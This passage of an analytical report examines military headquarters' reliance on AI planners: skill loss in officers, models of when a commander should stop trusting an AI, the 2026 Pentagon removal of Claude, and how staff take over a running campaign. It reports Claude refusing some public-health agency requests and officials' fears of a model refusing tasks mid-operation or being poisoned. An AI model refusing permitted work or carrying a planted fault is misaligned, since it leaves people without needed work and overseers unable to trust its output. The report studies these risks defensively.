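The effect on senior commanders comes later still, because armies promote them from within. Suppose, for illustration, that officers start learning to plan in their eighth year of service and command a division in their twenty-seventh. If a service stopped teaching unaided planning in 2028, the first division commander who had never learned it would take command in 2047. That commander would have to choose between courses of action, and perhaps lead a takeover, without ever having built a plan. The generals who made the decision would have retired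 long before. If the service restored the training in 2047, it would need another 19 years to produce division commanders who had received it, unless it also retrained officers in mid-career.

### Experiments on learning with AI

The model leaves open whether people who learn with AI fail to learn the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (published in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In the autumn of 2023, they assigned each of about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand pupils in total, to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a restricted tutor, also built on GPT-4, which was given the correct solutions, common mistakes,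 and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised with whatever help their class had, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

The classes without AI averaged 28 per cent on the practice problems. Compared with those classes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the restricted tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam, the classes without AI averaged 32 per cent. Pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those classes, while pupils who had used the restricted tutor did about as well as them.

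The chatbot's mistakes were probably not the main cause of the lower exam scores. It was right only about half the time when the researchers repeatedly gave it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", but pupils did not do significantly worse in the exam on the problems where it tended to reason wrongly. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and so engaged less with the material. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the restricted tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A headquarters that asked its officers whether they could still plan without AI might get equally unreliable answers.

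The restricted tutor is less promising for planning than it first appears. It more than doubled practice scores but didn't improve exam results, and it relied on teachers who already knew the answers. Instructors could write a model solution for a planning exercise, which may have several good ones, but nobody can do so for a real operation.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people closer to staff officers, who are also adults with years of professional experience. (Tamkin works for the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme.) The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone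 then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 per cent of the available marks, though Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 per cent. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. This is worrying for planning because an officer who supervises an AI mainly needs to find what is wrong with a plan.

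Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the AI group at work and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How programmers used the AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
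| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts took an average of two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it the whole task, and scored far higher. But the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more able or curious ones may have preferred to ask questions. If the method itself made the difference, people can learn while using AI without taking much longer.

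Both experiments tested people soon after they practised, on problems with correct answers. Yao describes a longer experiment by Autor and colleagues that is closer to staff work. Practising patent lawyers used AI for three months, and it improved the quality of their drafting. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of their scores were either poor or good. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If the same happened in a military staff, the average score would not show it.

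### What Go players learned from AI

The board game Go provides the best evidence that people can learn a great deal from a machine they could never beat. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a later program to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if the player had made the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016.

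The players might only have memorised the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement that memory could not explain. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, though by then almost every game had reached a position that had never occurred before. Players also responded better when an opponent deviated from the program's recommended moves. They had evidently learned something about how to judge a position.

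Shin and colleagues did not establish that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* suggests that they did. Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to the new software did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The same article reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones, which is encouraging for junior officers.

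Other studies also suggest that people can learn while using AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people with tutors' hints. Yao also mentions a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

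Whether AI helps or prevents learning seems to depend on whether learners do the work themselves when they practise, and whether they will later have to perform alone. Go professionals study with programs but play tournaments without them, so copying answers in training would do them little good. They also get quick, reliable feedback on every move. The Turkish pupils also faced an exam without AI, and it counted towards their grades. Many still asked AI for the answers, so the prospect of a test does not stop everyone from relying on it.

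In his own research, Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers on Codeforces, a practice site where nothing effectively prevents AI use, and looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no link to two elite competitions that ban AI, the ratings of those with stronger signs of AI use rose slightly less, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. He found no significant association among users who had reached those competitions. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. He could not observe AI use directly, and the competitors may differ from other users in other ways, but his explanation fits the other experiments.

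Planners could copy some of what works in Go. Officers could devise a course of action themselves and then have an AI play the enemy against it, which would give them quicker feedback than a real campaign. But the feedback would be less trustworthy than a Go program's, which can estimate a move's effect on the chance of winning because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. No AI can score a river crossing that way, and officers who practiced beating a flawed simulation could learn the wrong skills.

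### AI in the staff colleges

Many officers learn to plan above the level of a single unit at staff colleges, so what the colleges teach strongly influences *h*. Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), by two instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff College, describes a course that aims to teach the foundations first. Students study doctrine and the planning process, because someone who does not understand the process cannot tell when an AI has gone wrong. But the college also introduces AI early in the academic year. Students begin by matching simple AI functions to planning steps, and by the final exercises they are building their own tools.

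Some of those tools do work that requires judgment. One helped students identify the enemy's critical vulnerabilities and its centre of gravity, the source of strength on which everything else depends. Students may learn a lot about the analysis by building such a tool, but they probably learn much less by using one a classmate built. Small Wars Journal reports no test of how well the students plan without their tools.

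A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), which draws on surveys and usage data, reports that students used the model most during mission analysis and when working outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he had to act as a logistics or information planner. In the last exercise, where many students worked in their own specialties, they often found its answers redundant. They also tended to ask each other before asking the AI.

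This pattern raises concern about never-skilling because the students turned to AI where they had most to learn and were least able to notice a mistake. But basic explanations are most useful to people new to a field, and the better performers in Shen and Tamkin's study used AI for such explanations. The surveys do not show whether students asked for explanations or finished products.

Chapa and Cantu want colleges and planning teams to use AI more systematically, with required checkpoints when analyzing the mission, comparing courses of action and assessing risk. Augier and Porchia also want AI in the classroom, but they worry that officers who rely on it for planning will get too little experience of ambiguity and uncertainty. In a War on the Rocks essay on automating staff work, a writer who has served as a staff officer in the White House and the Pentagon calls analysis the riskiest step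 to automate. The writer wants people to frame a problem themselves before they turn to AI, which could then act as a devil's advocate.

Nobody in this debate wants to keep AI out of the colleges, but there is practical disagreement over when a student should first see the AI's answer. A checkpoint that requires students to compare their own finished analysis with the AI's makes them do the analysis, whereas students who see the AI's output first may only edit it. The experiments support making students try first, but no college appears to have published a comparison of officers taught in these two ways.

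Such a comparison would need a supervised exam without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, a quarter of participants still did. Supervision matters more if officers study from home. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the Army is reviewing its courses for captains and its staff-college-level education for ways to reduce relocations, including more distance learning.

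### Cutting staff posts in advance

Advocates of smaller staffs argue that if software does much of the work, a headquarters needs fewer people. *How AI Will Transform the Army Workforce*, from the American think tank SCSP, matched 131 Army officer specialties with similar civilian jobs and estimated that existing AI could heavily affect between 25 and 64 per cent of the officers' daily work. The figure was about 47 per cent for intelligence officers and 45 per cent for logisticians, who compile two of a staff's most important running estimates.

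The estimates are a poor basis for deciding how many officers to remove. A task that AI affects does not disappear, because someone may still have to check the result. The estimates also rely on a classification of civilian work, and in the survey of combat officers, only 11 from the infantry and five from the artillery answered about peacetime. SCSP itself calls the results a promising hypothesis.

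Even an accurate estimate of the savings would be little help in deciding how many people a staff needs when the AI fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI saves 40 per cent of the work of a 60-person staff and the service cuts the staff to 36. Without the AI, those 36 people must do the work of 60. If the work divides evenly, a plan that took six hours now takes ten. In the earlier example, where the AI fails at noon and the officers need an hour to check their running estimates, they finish at 11 p.m. instead of 7 p.m., one hour before the brigades need their orders. If only half of the 36 can plan unaided and the others cannot help, the plan takes twenty hours and is not ready until the next morning.

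Cuts could also reduce *h*. Junior officers often do the routine work that AI does most easily, and doing it helps them learn. Removing their posts saves money at once, but leaves the service with fewer people who have worked on a plan.

There are still good arguments for smaller headquarters. A large one is easier for an enemy to find and attack, and each officer in a small one may take a bigger part in planning. A service also doesn't have to cut posts to benefit from the time AI saves. SCSP recommends spending every hour that AI frees on training, readiness and warfighting, which could include practice in planning without it. A service that has already cut posts to match the expected savings will not have those hours. It can restore the posts in a later budget, but it may need a decade to produce experienced planners to fill them.

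## Deciding to stop using the AI: failure, jamming and distrust

A staff that can plan without AI is useful only if the commander turns to it in time. How hard that decision is depends on whether the AI fails outright, an enemy jams the links it needs, or the commander stops trusting it while it still works.

### Three ways to lose the AI

An outage is easy to recognise because the screen stops responding when a server loses power or a supplier's service goes down. The staff keeps its radios, contact with the units and whatever picture of the situation it saved before the failure. Officers know how old that picture is and have no particular reason to think it was wrong. They mainly have to decide how long to wait for repairs.

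The officers can work out how long they can afford to wait for the AI. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, the AI fails at noon, the brigades need orders by midnight, and the officers need one hour to check their running estimates and six to plan, so they can wait until five in the afternoon. The reduced staff of 36, which needs ten hours to plan after the same check, can wait only until one. It is safer to start planning at once and drop the work if the AI comes back, since that wastes only the officers' effort.

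Jamming is messier because its effect is often partial. An enemy jams a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A brigade might lose its satellite link but keep its short-range radios, or hear from only three of its five battalions. An AI running on a computer inside the headquarters would keep producing plans, using positions for the silent battalions that might be hours old. Staff might not notice this from the finished plan, but they could see it on a map that shows the time of each unit's last report.

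Switching to human planners does not bring back the missing information, because they rely on the same reports. They also need the same links to send out their orders. But they may cope better without the information, because an officer waiting for a battalion's report knows that it has not arrived and can send someone to find out.

A commander may distrust the AI while it is still working and its plans arrive on time and look as good as ever. The doubts might come from a strange order, a warning that the enemy has broken into the network, or a software update after which the AI behaves differently, but none of these proves that anything is wrong.

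A staff that stops trusting the AI also has to doubt its past work. The staff can't rely on running estimates the AI compiled, and units are already carrying out orders the AI drafted. Suppose officers discover on the tenth day of a campaign that the AI has been overstating how much weight bridges can carry. They have to recheck all ten days of estimates and orders unless they can work out when the error began. If they trace it to an update on the eighth day, they only have to recheck the two days since.

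| | Outage | Jamming | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the staff finds out | The system stops responding | Some links fail or work badly | Suspicion, without a clear signal |
| Earlier data and orders | Usable but ageing | Usable but ageing, with gaps | In doubt, perhaps from an unknown date |
| Contact with its own units | Usually intact | Partly or wholly lost | Intact |
| What the commander must decide | How long to wait for repairs | How to plan with information missing | Whether to stop using the AI at all |

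This comparison is an inference from how headquarters work, and real cases will overlap. A cyber attack could shut down part of a system and corrupt the rest. A commander who stops using the AI at the first doubt is as easy to manipulate as one who never stops, because an enemy could spread a false report that it had tampered with the AI to make the commander give up a working system.

### How much suspicion is enough

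In a simple model where the AI is either sound or unsound, the decision to stop using it depends on four quantities. The first is the probability *p* that the AI is unsound. The other three are measured against the plan the human staff would make, which scores zero. A sound AI's plan is better than the human plan by *G*, an unsound AI's plan is worse by *L*, and switching to the human staff subtracts *S* because of delay and confusion.

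If the commander keeps using the AI, the average result is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. If the commander stops, the result is −*S*. Stopping is better when

−*S* > (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*G* + *S*)/(*G* + *L*).

With invented values of *G* = 10, *L* = 50 and *S* = 5, the threshold is 15/60, or 0.25. The commander should stop using the AI once the chance that it is unsound exceeds one in four.

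If the staff has lost practice and its plan is 20 points worse, the AI's advantage over the staff when sound rises to 30 and its disadvantage when unsound falls to 30, even though the AI hasn't changed. The threshold becomes 35/60, or about 0.58. The commander should now keep using the AI even if it is slightly more likely than not to be unsound, because the staff's own plan is so poor. If the staff's plan worsens by more than 45 points, the threshold passes 1, and the commander should keep the AI even when certain that it is unsound.

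The harm done by a weak staff is therefore easy to miss. At *p* = 0.4, a commander with the strong staff stops using the AI and loses 5 points. A commander with the weak staff keeps using it and loses 14 on average, measured against the strong staff's plan. That is the right choice, since stopping would lose 25. An inspector reviewing the decision would find nothing wrong with it, although the headquarters lost 9 more points than it would have if its officers had kept practising.

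Commanders also have to build up their estimate of *p* from small pieces of evidence. Suppose a commander starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that the AI is unsound. The staff then notices a senseless order, which an unsound AI produces five times as often as a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the suspicion rises to 21 per cent. A second such order, independent of the first, raises it to 57 per cent, and a third to 87 per cent. The commander with the strong staff stops using the AI after the second order. The commander with the weak staff is still just short of the threshold and waits for a third, which might lose a battalion.

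Skill loss also slows this process. Officers who have lost their sense of what is reasonable will miss some senseless orders and mistake some clever ones for errors. An order that seems strange is then weaker evidence about the AI, so the commander needs to see more of them before reaching the same level of suspicion.

The threshold also depends on how much of the campaign remains, because switching disrupts the staff only once, while the AI's gains or losses continue until the campaign ends. If *G* and *L* are daily figures and ten days remain, the threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.18 for the strong staff, and from 0.58 to only 0.51 for the weak one. The gap might narrow if the weak staff improved as it worked, which is likely if its officers once knew how to plan.

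The commander may also be able to check the AI before deciding. At the threshold of 0.25, stopping and continuing both lose 5 points on average. With a perfect check, the commander would keep a sound AI and drop an unsound one, gaining 6.25 points on average. The check would therefore be worth up to 11.25 points in delay and effort. Real checks are imperfect, but even a rough one, such as phoning two battalions to compare their fuel with the AI's figures, helps most when the decision is this close.

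No commander will know these numbers, and lives, ground and time don't convert neatly into points. The calculation also uses averages, so a commander who can't risk losing the whole force should stop using the AI sooner than the formula indicates, unless the human plan carries the same risk. The calculation is more useful in peacetime, for working out which events should lead a headquarters to suspend the AI, because a tired commander in the middle of a battle will find it easier to keep using the AI than to stop.

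### The removal of Claude during the war with Iran

In 2026, on the eve of a war, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude, an AI they had come to depend on. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to be working on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude worked more like a chatbot placed on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. The case is therefore about losing an assistant that searched and summarised, since Claude did not direct the campaign.

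The Pentagon's leaders noticed their dependence in January, after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. The company called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a task during the next such operation. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Michael raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that the leadership realised it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Michael later added his worry that a rogue developer could "poison the model", leaving a system that nobody could trust.

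By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were already arguing over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

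On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its Pentagon services over to another provider. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered it removed from all systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

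The military went on using Claude in the war. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Two days later Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, reported that some staff were complying with the order because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Others delayed, or prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. An IT contractor called Claude the best of the models and said that xAI's rival model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

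The same official said that people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. This is a small example, but it is the closest the public record comes to showing a human fallback in use. Searching a dataset is production work in the sense used earlier, and the official gave no figures for how much longer it took or how many mistakes people made. Nobody reported that a staff had gone back to developing courses of action without AI.

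The people who were slow to stop using Claude after their leadership condemned it thought it was sound and better than the alternatives. With *p* close to zero, they would have carried on whatever the stopping threshold, so the threshold doesn't explain the delay. Dependence certainly played a part, as Stanley's estimate shows. The distrust was their superiors', and it was directed mainly at the supplier. A commander who orders a staff to stop using an AI may meet the same resistance, especially if the officers can't see what is wrong with it and have no other way to finish their work on time.

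Estimates of how long a replacement would take varied widely because people were describing different jobs. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Before the order, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* cited people familiar with the dispute who said the military might need three months, and perhaps a year or more, to regain an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. Operators would have to reconfigure the data going into the new models and check that the models worked as expected. The head of a software security contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, which relied on prompts and workflows that developers had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

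The work took more than seven months. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the end-of-August deadline had passed when Michael said, on 10 September, that the transition was about 90 per cent complete. He said that the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

The BBC reported in October that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering. Its sources said that Claude had supported operations against Iran, and one said that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, the Polish broadcaster TVN24's account of the BBC report, adds that the reason for the missed deadline is unknown. The BBC's report is compatible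 with Michael's claims if the people still using Claude were among the remaining 10 per cent, but neither he nor the BBC's sources offered a way to check. Also in October, a department spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

Those seven months are a poor guide to how long a staff would need to resume planning by itself. Much of the work was certifying and rebuilding software, whereas a commander can order officers to stop using an AI system in a minute. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because Claude kept working, nobody had to throw out its earlier analyses, and other companies were ready to supply a substitute. A headquarters that lost its AI to an enemy would have none of these advantages.

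### Two courts on whether to trust the same system

The lawsuits show how hard it is to settle whether an AI deserves trust, even with months to consider it. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The California court temporarily blocked one of the designations on 26 March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that judges should not manage how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

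The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

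On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to the ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from performing some government tasks, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had then left the department unsure whether it would work when needed. The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

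The evidence of refusals is limited. The California order describes one incident from 2025, in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military had a separate version with fewer restrictions.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude's military analysis was accurate, which is what a commander would most want to know. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

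Shortly before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it contradictory to label the same product a security risk and essential to security. The California judge took the threat as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. That is a fair inference about motives, but both labels can be accurate for a headquarters. An AI is essential when the alternative is poor, and the threshold calculation shows that a commander has to tolerate the most risk from the AI in that situation.

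### A second AI instead of human planners

The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Claude by buying AI from more suppliers. "I need redundancy," Michael said in March, and he wanted every supplier on the same terms. In September he said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who made it, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The department has since signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

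Switching to a second AI has advantages over falling back on humans. It works at the speed the headquarters is used to, needs no extra officers, and protects against one supplier's outage, bankruptcy or change of terms. The replacement may even be better. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster, though he was defending his own decision and gave no measurements.

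But the second system has to be ready beforehand. Every model fails in its own way, and people who have used one for months learn which of its answers to check, according to Scientific American. After a switch, they will look for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Kahn told the magazine she worried that the early stages would carry a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine. A headquarters could reduce this risk by using both systems regularly, but it would then have to maintain two sets of workflows.

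The main weakness of a second AI is that it may fail at the same time as the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two systems is down on 5 per cent of days. If their failures are independent, both will be down on one day in 400. But if a fifth of each system's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a power cut or a damaged cable, both will be down on about one day in 86.

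An outage that affects both AIs is at least visible. But when staff doubt an AI's answer, a second AI with the same fault may agree with the first and appear to confirm the mistake. If both read the same fuel reports through the same Maven system, and someone has falsified the reports, both will plan an advance that the battalion can't complete. Two models trained on much of the same text might also make the same wrong assumption about an enemy. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Replacing it changed the supplier, but the department still cannot see why its AI gives a particular answer.

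The stopping calculation can include a second AI. This example keeps the earlier figures and assumes a 40 per cent chance that the first AI is unsound. The second AI is unsound only if it shares the first AI's fault. Its plan is 8 points better than the strong staff's if it is sound and 50 points worse if it is unsound. Every switch loses 5 points.

| Choice when *p* = 0.4 | Average result |
|---|---|
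| Keep the first AI | −14 |
| Switch to a second AI that shares a tenth of the first one's faults | +0.7 |
| Switch to a second AI that shares half of them | −8.6 |
| Switch to the strong human staff | −5 |
| Switch to the weak human staff | −25 |

A second AI that shares few faults with the first is better than even the strong staff. If it shares half of them, the strong staff is better, but the weak staff is still the worst option. The choice between a second supplier and human planners therefore depends largely on how many faults two military AIs share, and nobody appears to have published an estimate. A service could start to estimate this by giving its AI systems the same exercises, including some with falsified data, and counting how often they make the same mistake.

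A local model, which runs on computers that the headquarters owns, would keep working if a cable broke, if the enemy jammed the satellite link or if the supplier ended the contract. But it would have no more information than anyone else about battalions that couldn't report, and its hardware would need power and protection in the field. A model small enough to run there might also produce worse plans.

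Local control would not end distrust of the supplier either. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The Washington court still found a risk, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A headquarters can refuse updates, but it can't easily tell what the supplier trained into the copy it already has.

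Other suppliers may impose similar limits. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then added safeguards against surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. Whether or not such limits are right, a department that wants a backup supplier because of one company's conditions can't assume that the backup will impose none.

Human planners are not fully independent of the AI, since they may read the same falsified reports. In DASH-3, crews working without AI produced viable options only about half the time. But human planners can telephone the battalion, ask an officer who has seen the bridge, or notice that a report doesn't fit what they know of its sender. They can make these checks only if they still have the necessary knowledge and habits, which buying a second AI does nothing to preserve. It may even speed up their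 loss. One official told Vincent in September that he had forbidden his team to bring him any product they hadn't run through AI at least once.

During an outage or a dispute with a single company, switching to a second AI that the staff already knows how to use is probably a better first step than human planning. It is quicker, and the first system's earlier work is still good. During jamming, a second AI helps only if it runs locally, and even then it is limited by the reports that get through. Human planning is most valuable when the commander suspects the data or the AI itself, because a second AI is then most likely to have the same fault. Officers will then also have to decide which of the AI's earlier orders to keep while units are still carrying them out.

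## Taking over a campaign already under way

A staff that takes over a campaign from an AI inherits convoys on the road, battalions in contact with the enemy and orders that none of its officers wrote. It has to plan while all of this continues, whereas a staff that plans an operation from the start usually has some time before the first unit moves.

### The steps of a takeover

The staff has to find out where its forces are and what orders they are following, identify the actions that can no longer be called off, issue a holding order, make a new plan and send it out. This sequence is an inference from how headquarters work, and no military has published a test of it.

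The staff asks every unit for its position, strength, supplies and the last order it received. The last order matters because headquarters may have a record of orders that never arrived, or a battalion may still be following an order that the AI has since replaced. Officers who suspect the AI's data should hear the unit's answer before they look at that data, because someone who has already seen a figure is likely to accept anything close to it. The enemy's position is harder to check. War on the Rocks points out that an enemy can deceive an AI with decoy formations and false signals without tampering with its software, so the staff may have to send scouts to confirm what the map shows.

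Turning off an AI leaves its figures and decisions behind. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that an AI's output stays in an organisation's records, where people treat it as fact and base later decisions on it. One of his cases is an algorithm that the Dutch tax office used to flag suspicious benefit claims. An inquiry found that the office had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In 2021, after the office had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Frimpong's proposed checklist for withdrawing an AI includes freezing the record of the decisions it influenced. He has not tested the checklist. A headquarters would need such a record within the hour, stored outside the AI.

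The record will be harder to read if several AI agents produced the plan together. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) notes, in a review of other research, that one agent's output often becomes another's input, which spreads errors and makes them hard to trace.

The staff won't be able to reverse some of the AI's decisions, because a missile is in the air, engineers have blown a bridge, or a battalion is already fighting and can't easily stop. Other decisions are reversible only for a while. A convoy, for example, can turn round until the road behind it closes. The staff needs a list of both kinds, with a deadline for reversing each decision of the second kind, because the new plan has to work around any decisions that haven't been reversed.

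The holding order tells units what to do until the new plan arrives, and which of the AI's orders still apply. "Stop where you are" is quick to send but can be dangerous. A battalion halfway across a river is more exposed there than on either bank, and the fuel trucks behind it should probably keep driving.

The staff then makes the new plan with the cycle described earlier, though it will have time to consider fewer courses of action. After receiving the plan, brigades and battalions need time to turn it into plans of their own. As a rule of thumb, US Army doctrine says a headquarters should use a third of the available time and leave two-thirds to the units below it.

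### The time condition

Let *a* be the hours the staff needs to establish the situation, *b* the hours to find what it can't recall, *c* the hours to write and deliver the holding order, *d* the hours to make the new plan, and *e* the hours to send it out and let the units prepare. The takeover works only if

*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e* < *U*,

where *U* is the time until the position becomes unrecoverable, meaning that no plan could then save the force from a serious defeat. The hours a commander spends deciding whether to stop using the AI come out of *U* as well.

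A holding order is worth the effort because it lengthens *U*. Until it arrives, units keep following the old plan, which may be leading them to disaster. The staff must therefore complete the first three steps before the old plan does irreparable harm, and all five before the enemy can break the position the units are holding.

Suppose a division's commander stops using the AI at 06:00, during an attack across a river. The leading brigade is already well beyond the far bank. If the brigade is still advancing at 13:00, it will not have enough fuel to return. If it halts before then, it can defend itself until noon the next day, when an enemy reserve will reach the bridges.

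Rasch and colleagues say the detailed analysis of a brigade's plan takes two to eight hours. A division has more units to coordinate, so this example allows eight hours for its whole new plan. That is probably optimistic, and a corps would need longer. Under the rule of thumb, the brigades and battalions then get 16 hours. The other times in the example are invented.

| Step | Staff with its own running estimates | Staff that must rebuild the picture by radio |
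|---|---|---|
| Establish positions and current orders | 2 hours, done at 08:00 | 8 hours, done at 14:00 |
| Find what it can't recall | 1 hour, done at 09:00 | 1 hour, done at 15:00 |
| Write and deliver the holding order | 1 hour, done at 10:00 | 1 hour, done at 16:00 |
| Make the new plan | 8 hours, done at 18:00 | 8 hours, done at midnight |
| Send it out and let units prepare | 16 hours, done at 10:00 next day | 16 hours, done at 16:00 next day |

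The first staff meets both deadlines, with three hours to spare on one and two on the other. The second misses both.

An hour lost in planning delays the result more than an hour lost in establishing the situation. If the lower units always get twice as long as the division, the last two steps together take 3*d*, so each extra hour the division spends on its plan delays the result by three hours. The first staff has used four of its 30 hours by the time the holding order arrives, so it has at most 8 hours 40 minutes for the plan. A staff that took ten hours would be four hours late. Headquarters can reduce the delay by sending a warning order, a short notice of what is coming, so that brigades begin preparing before the plan is complete.

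### Why supervisors lose track of the operation

The officers in the second column have been working all along with the AI's map in front of them. They struggle because they have lost situation awareness, which is the psychologists' term for knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

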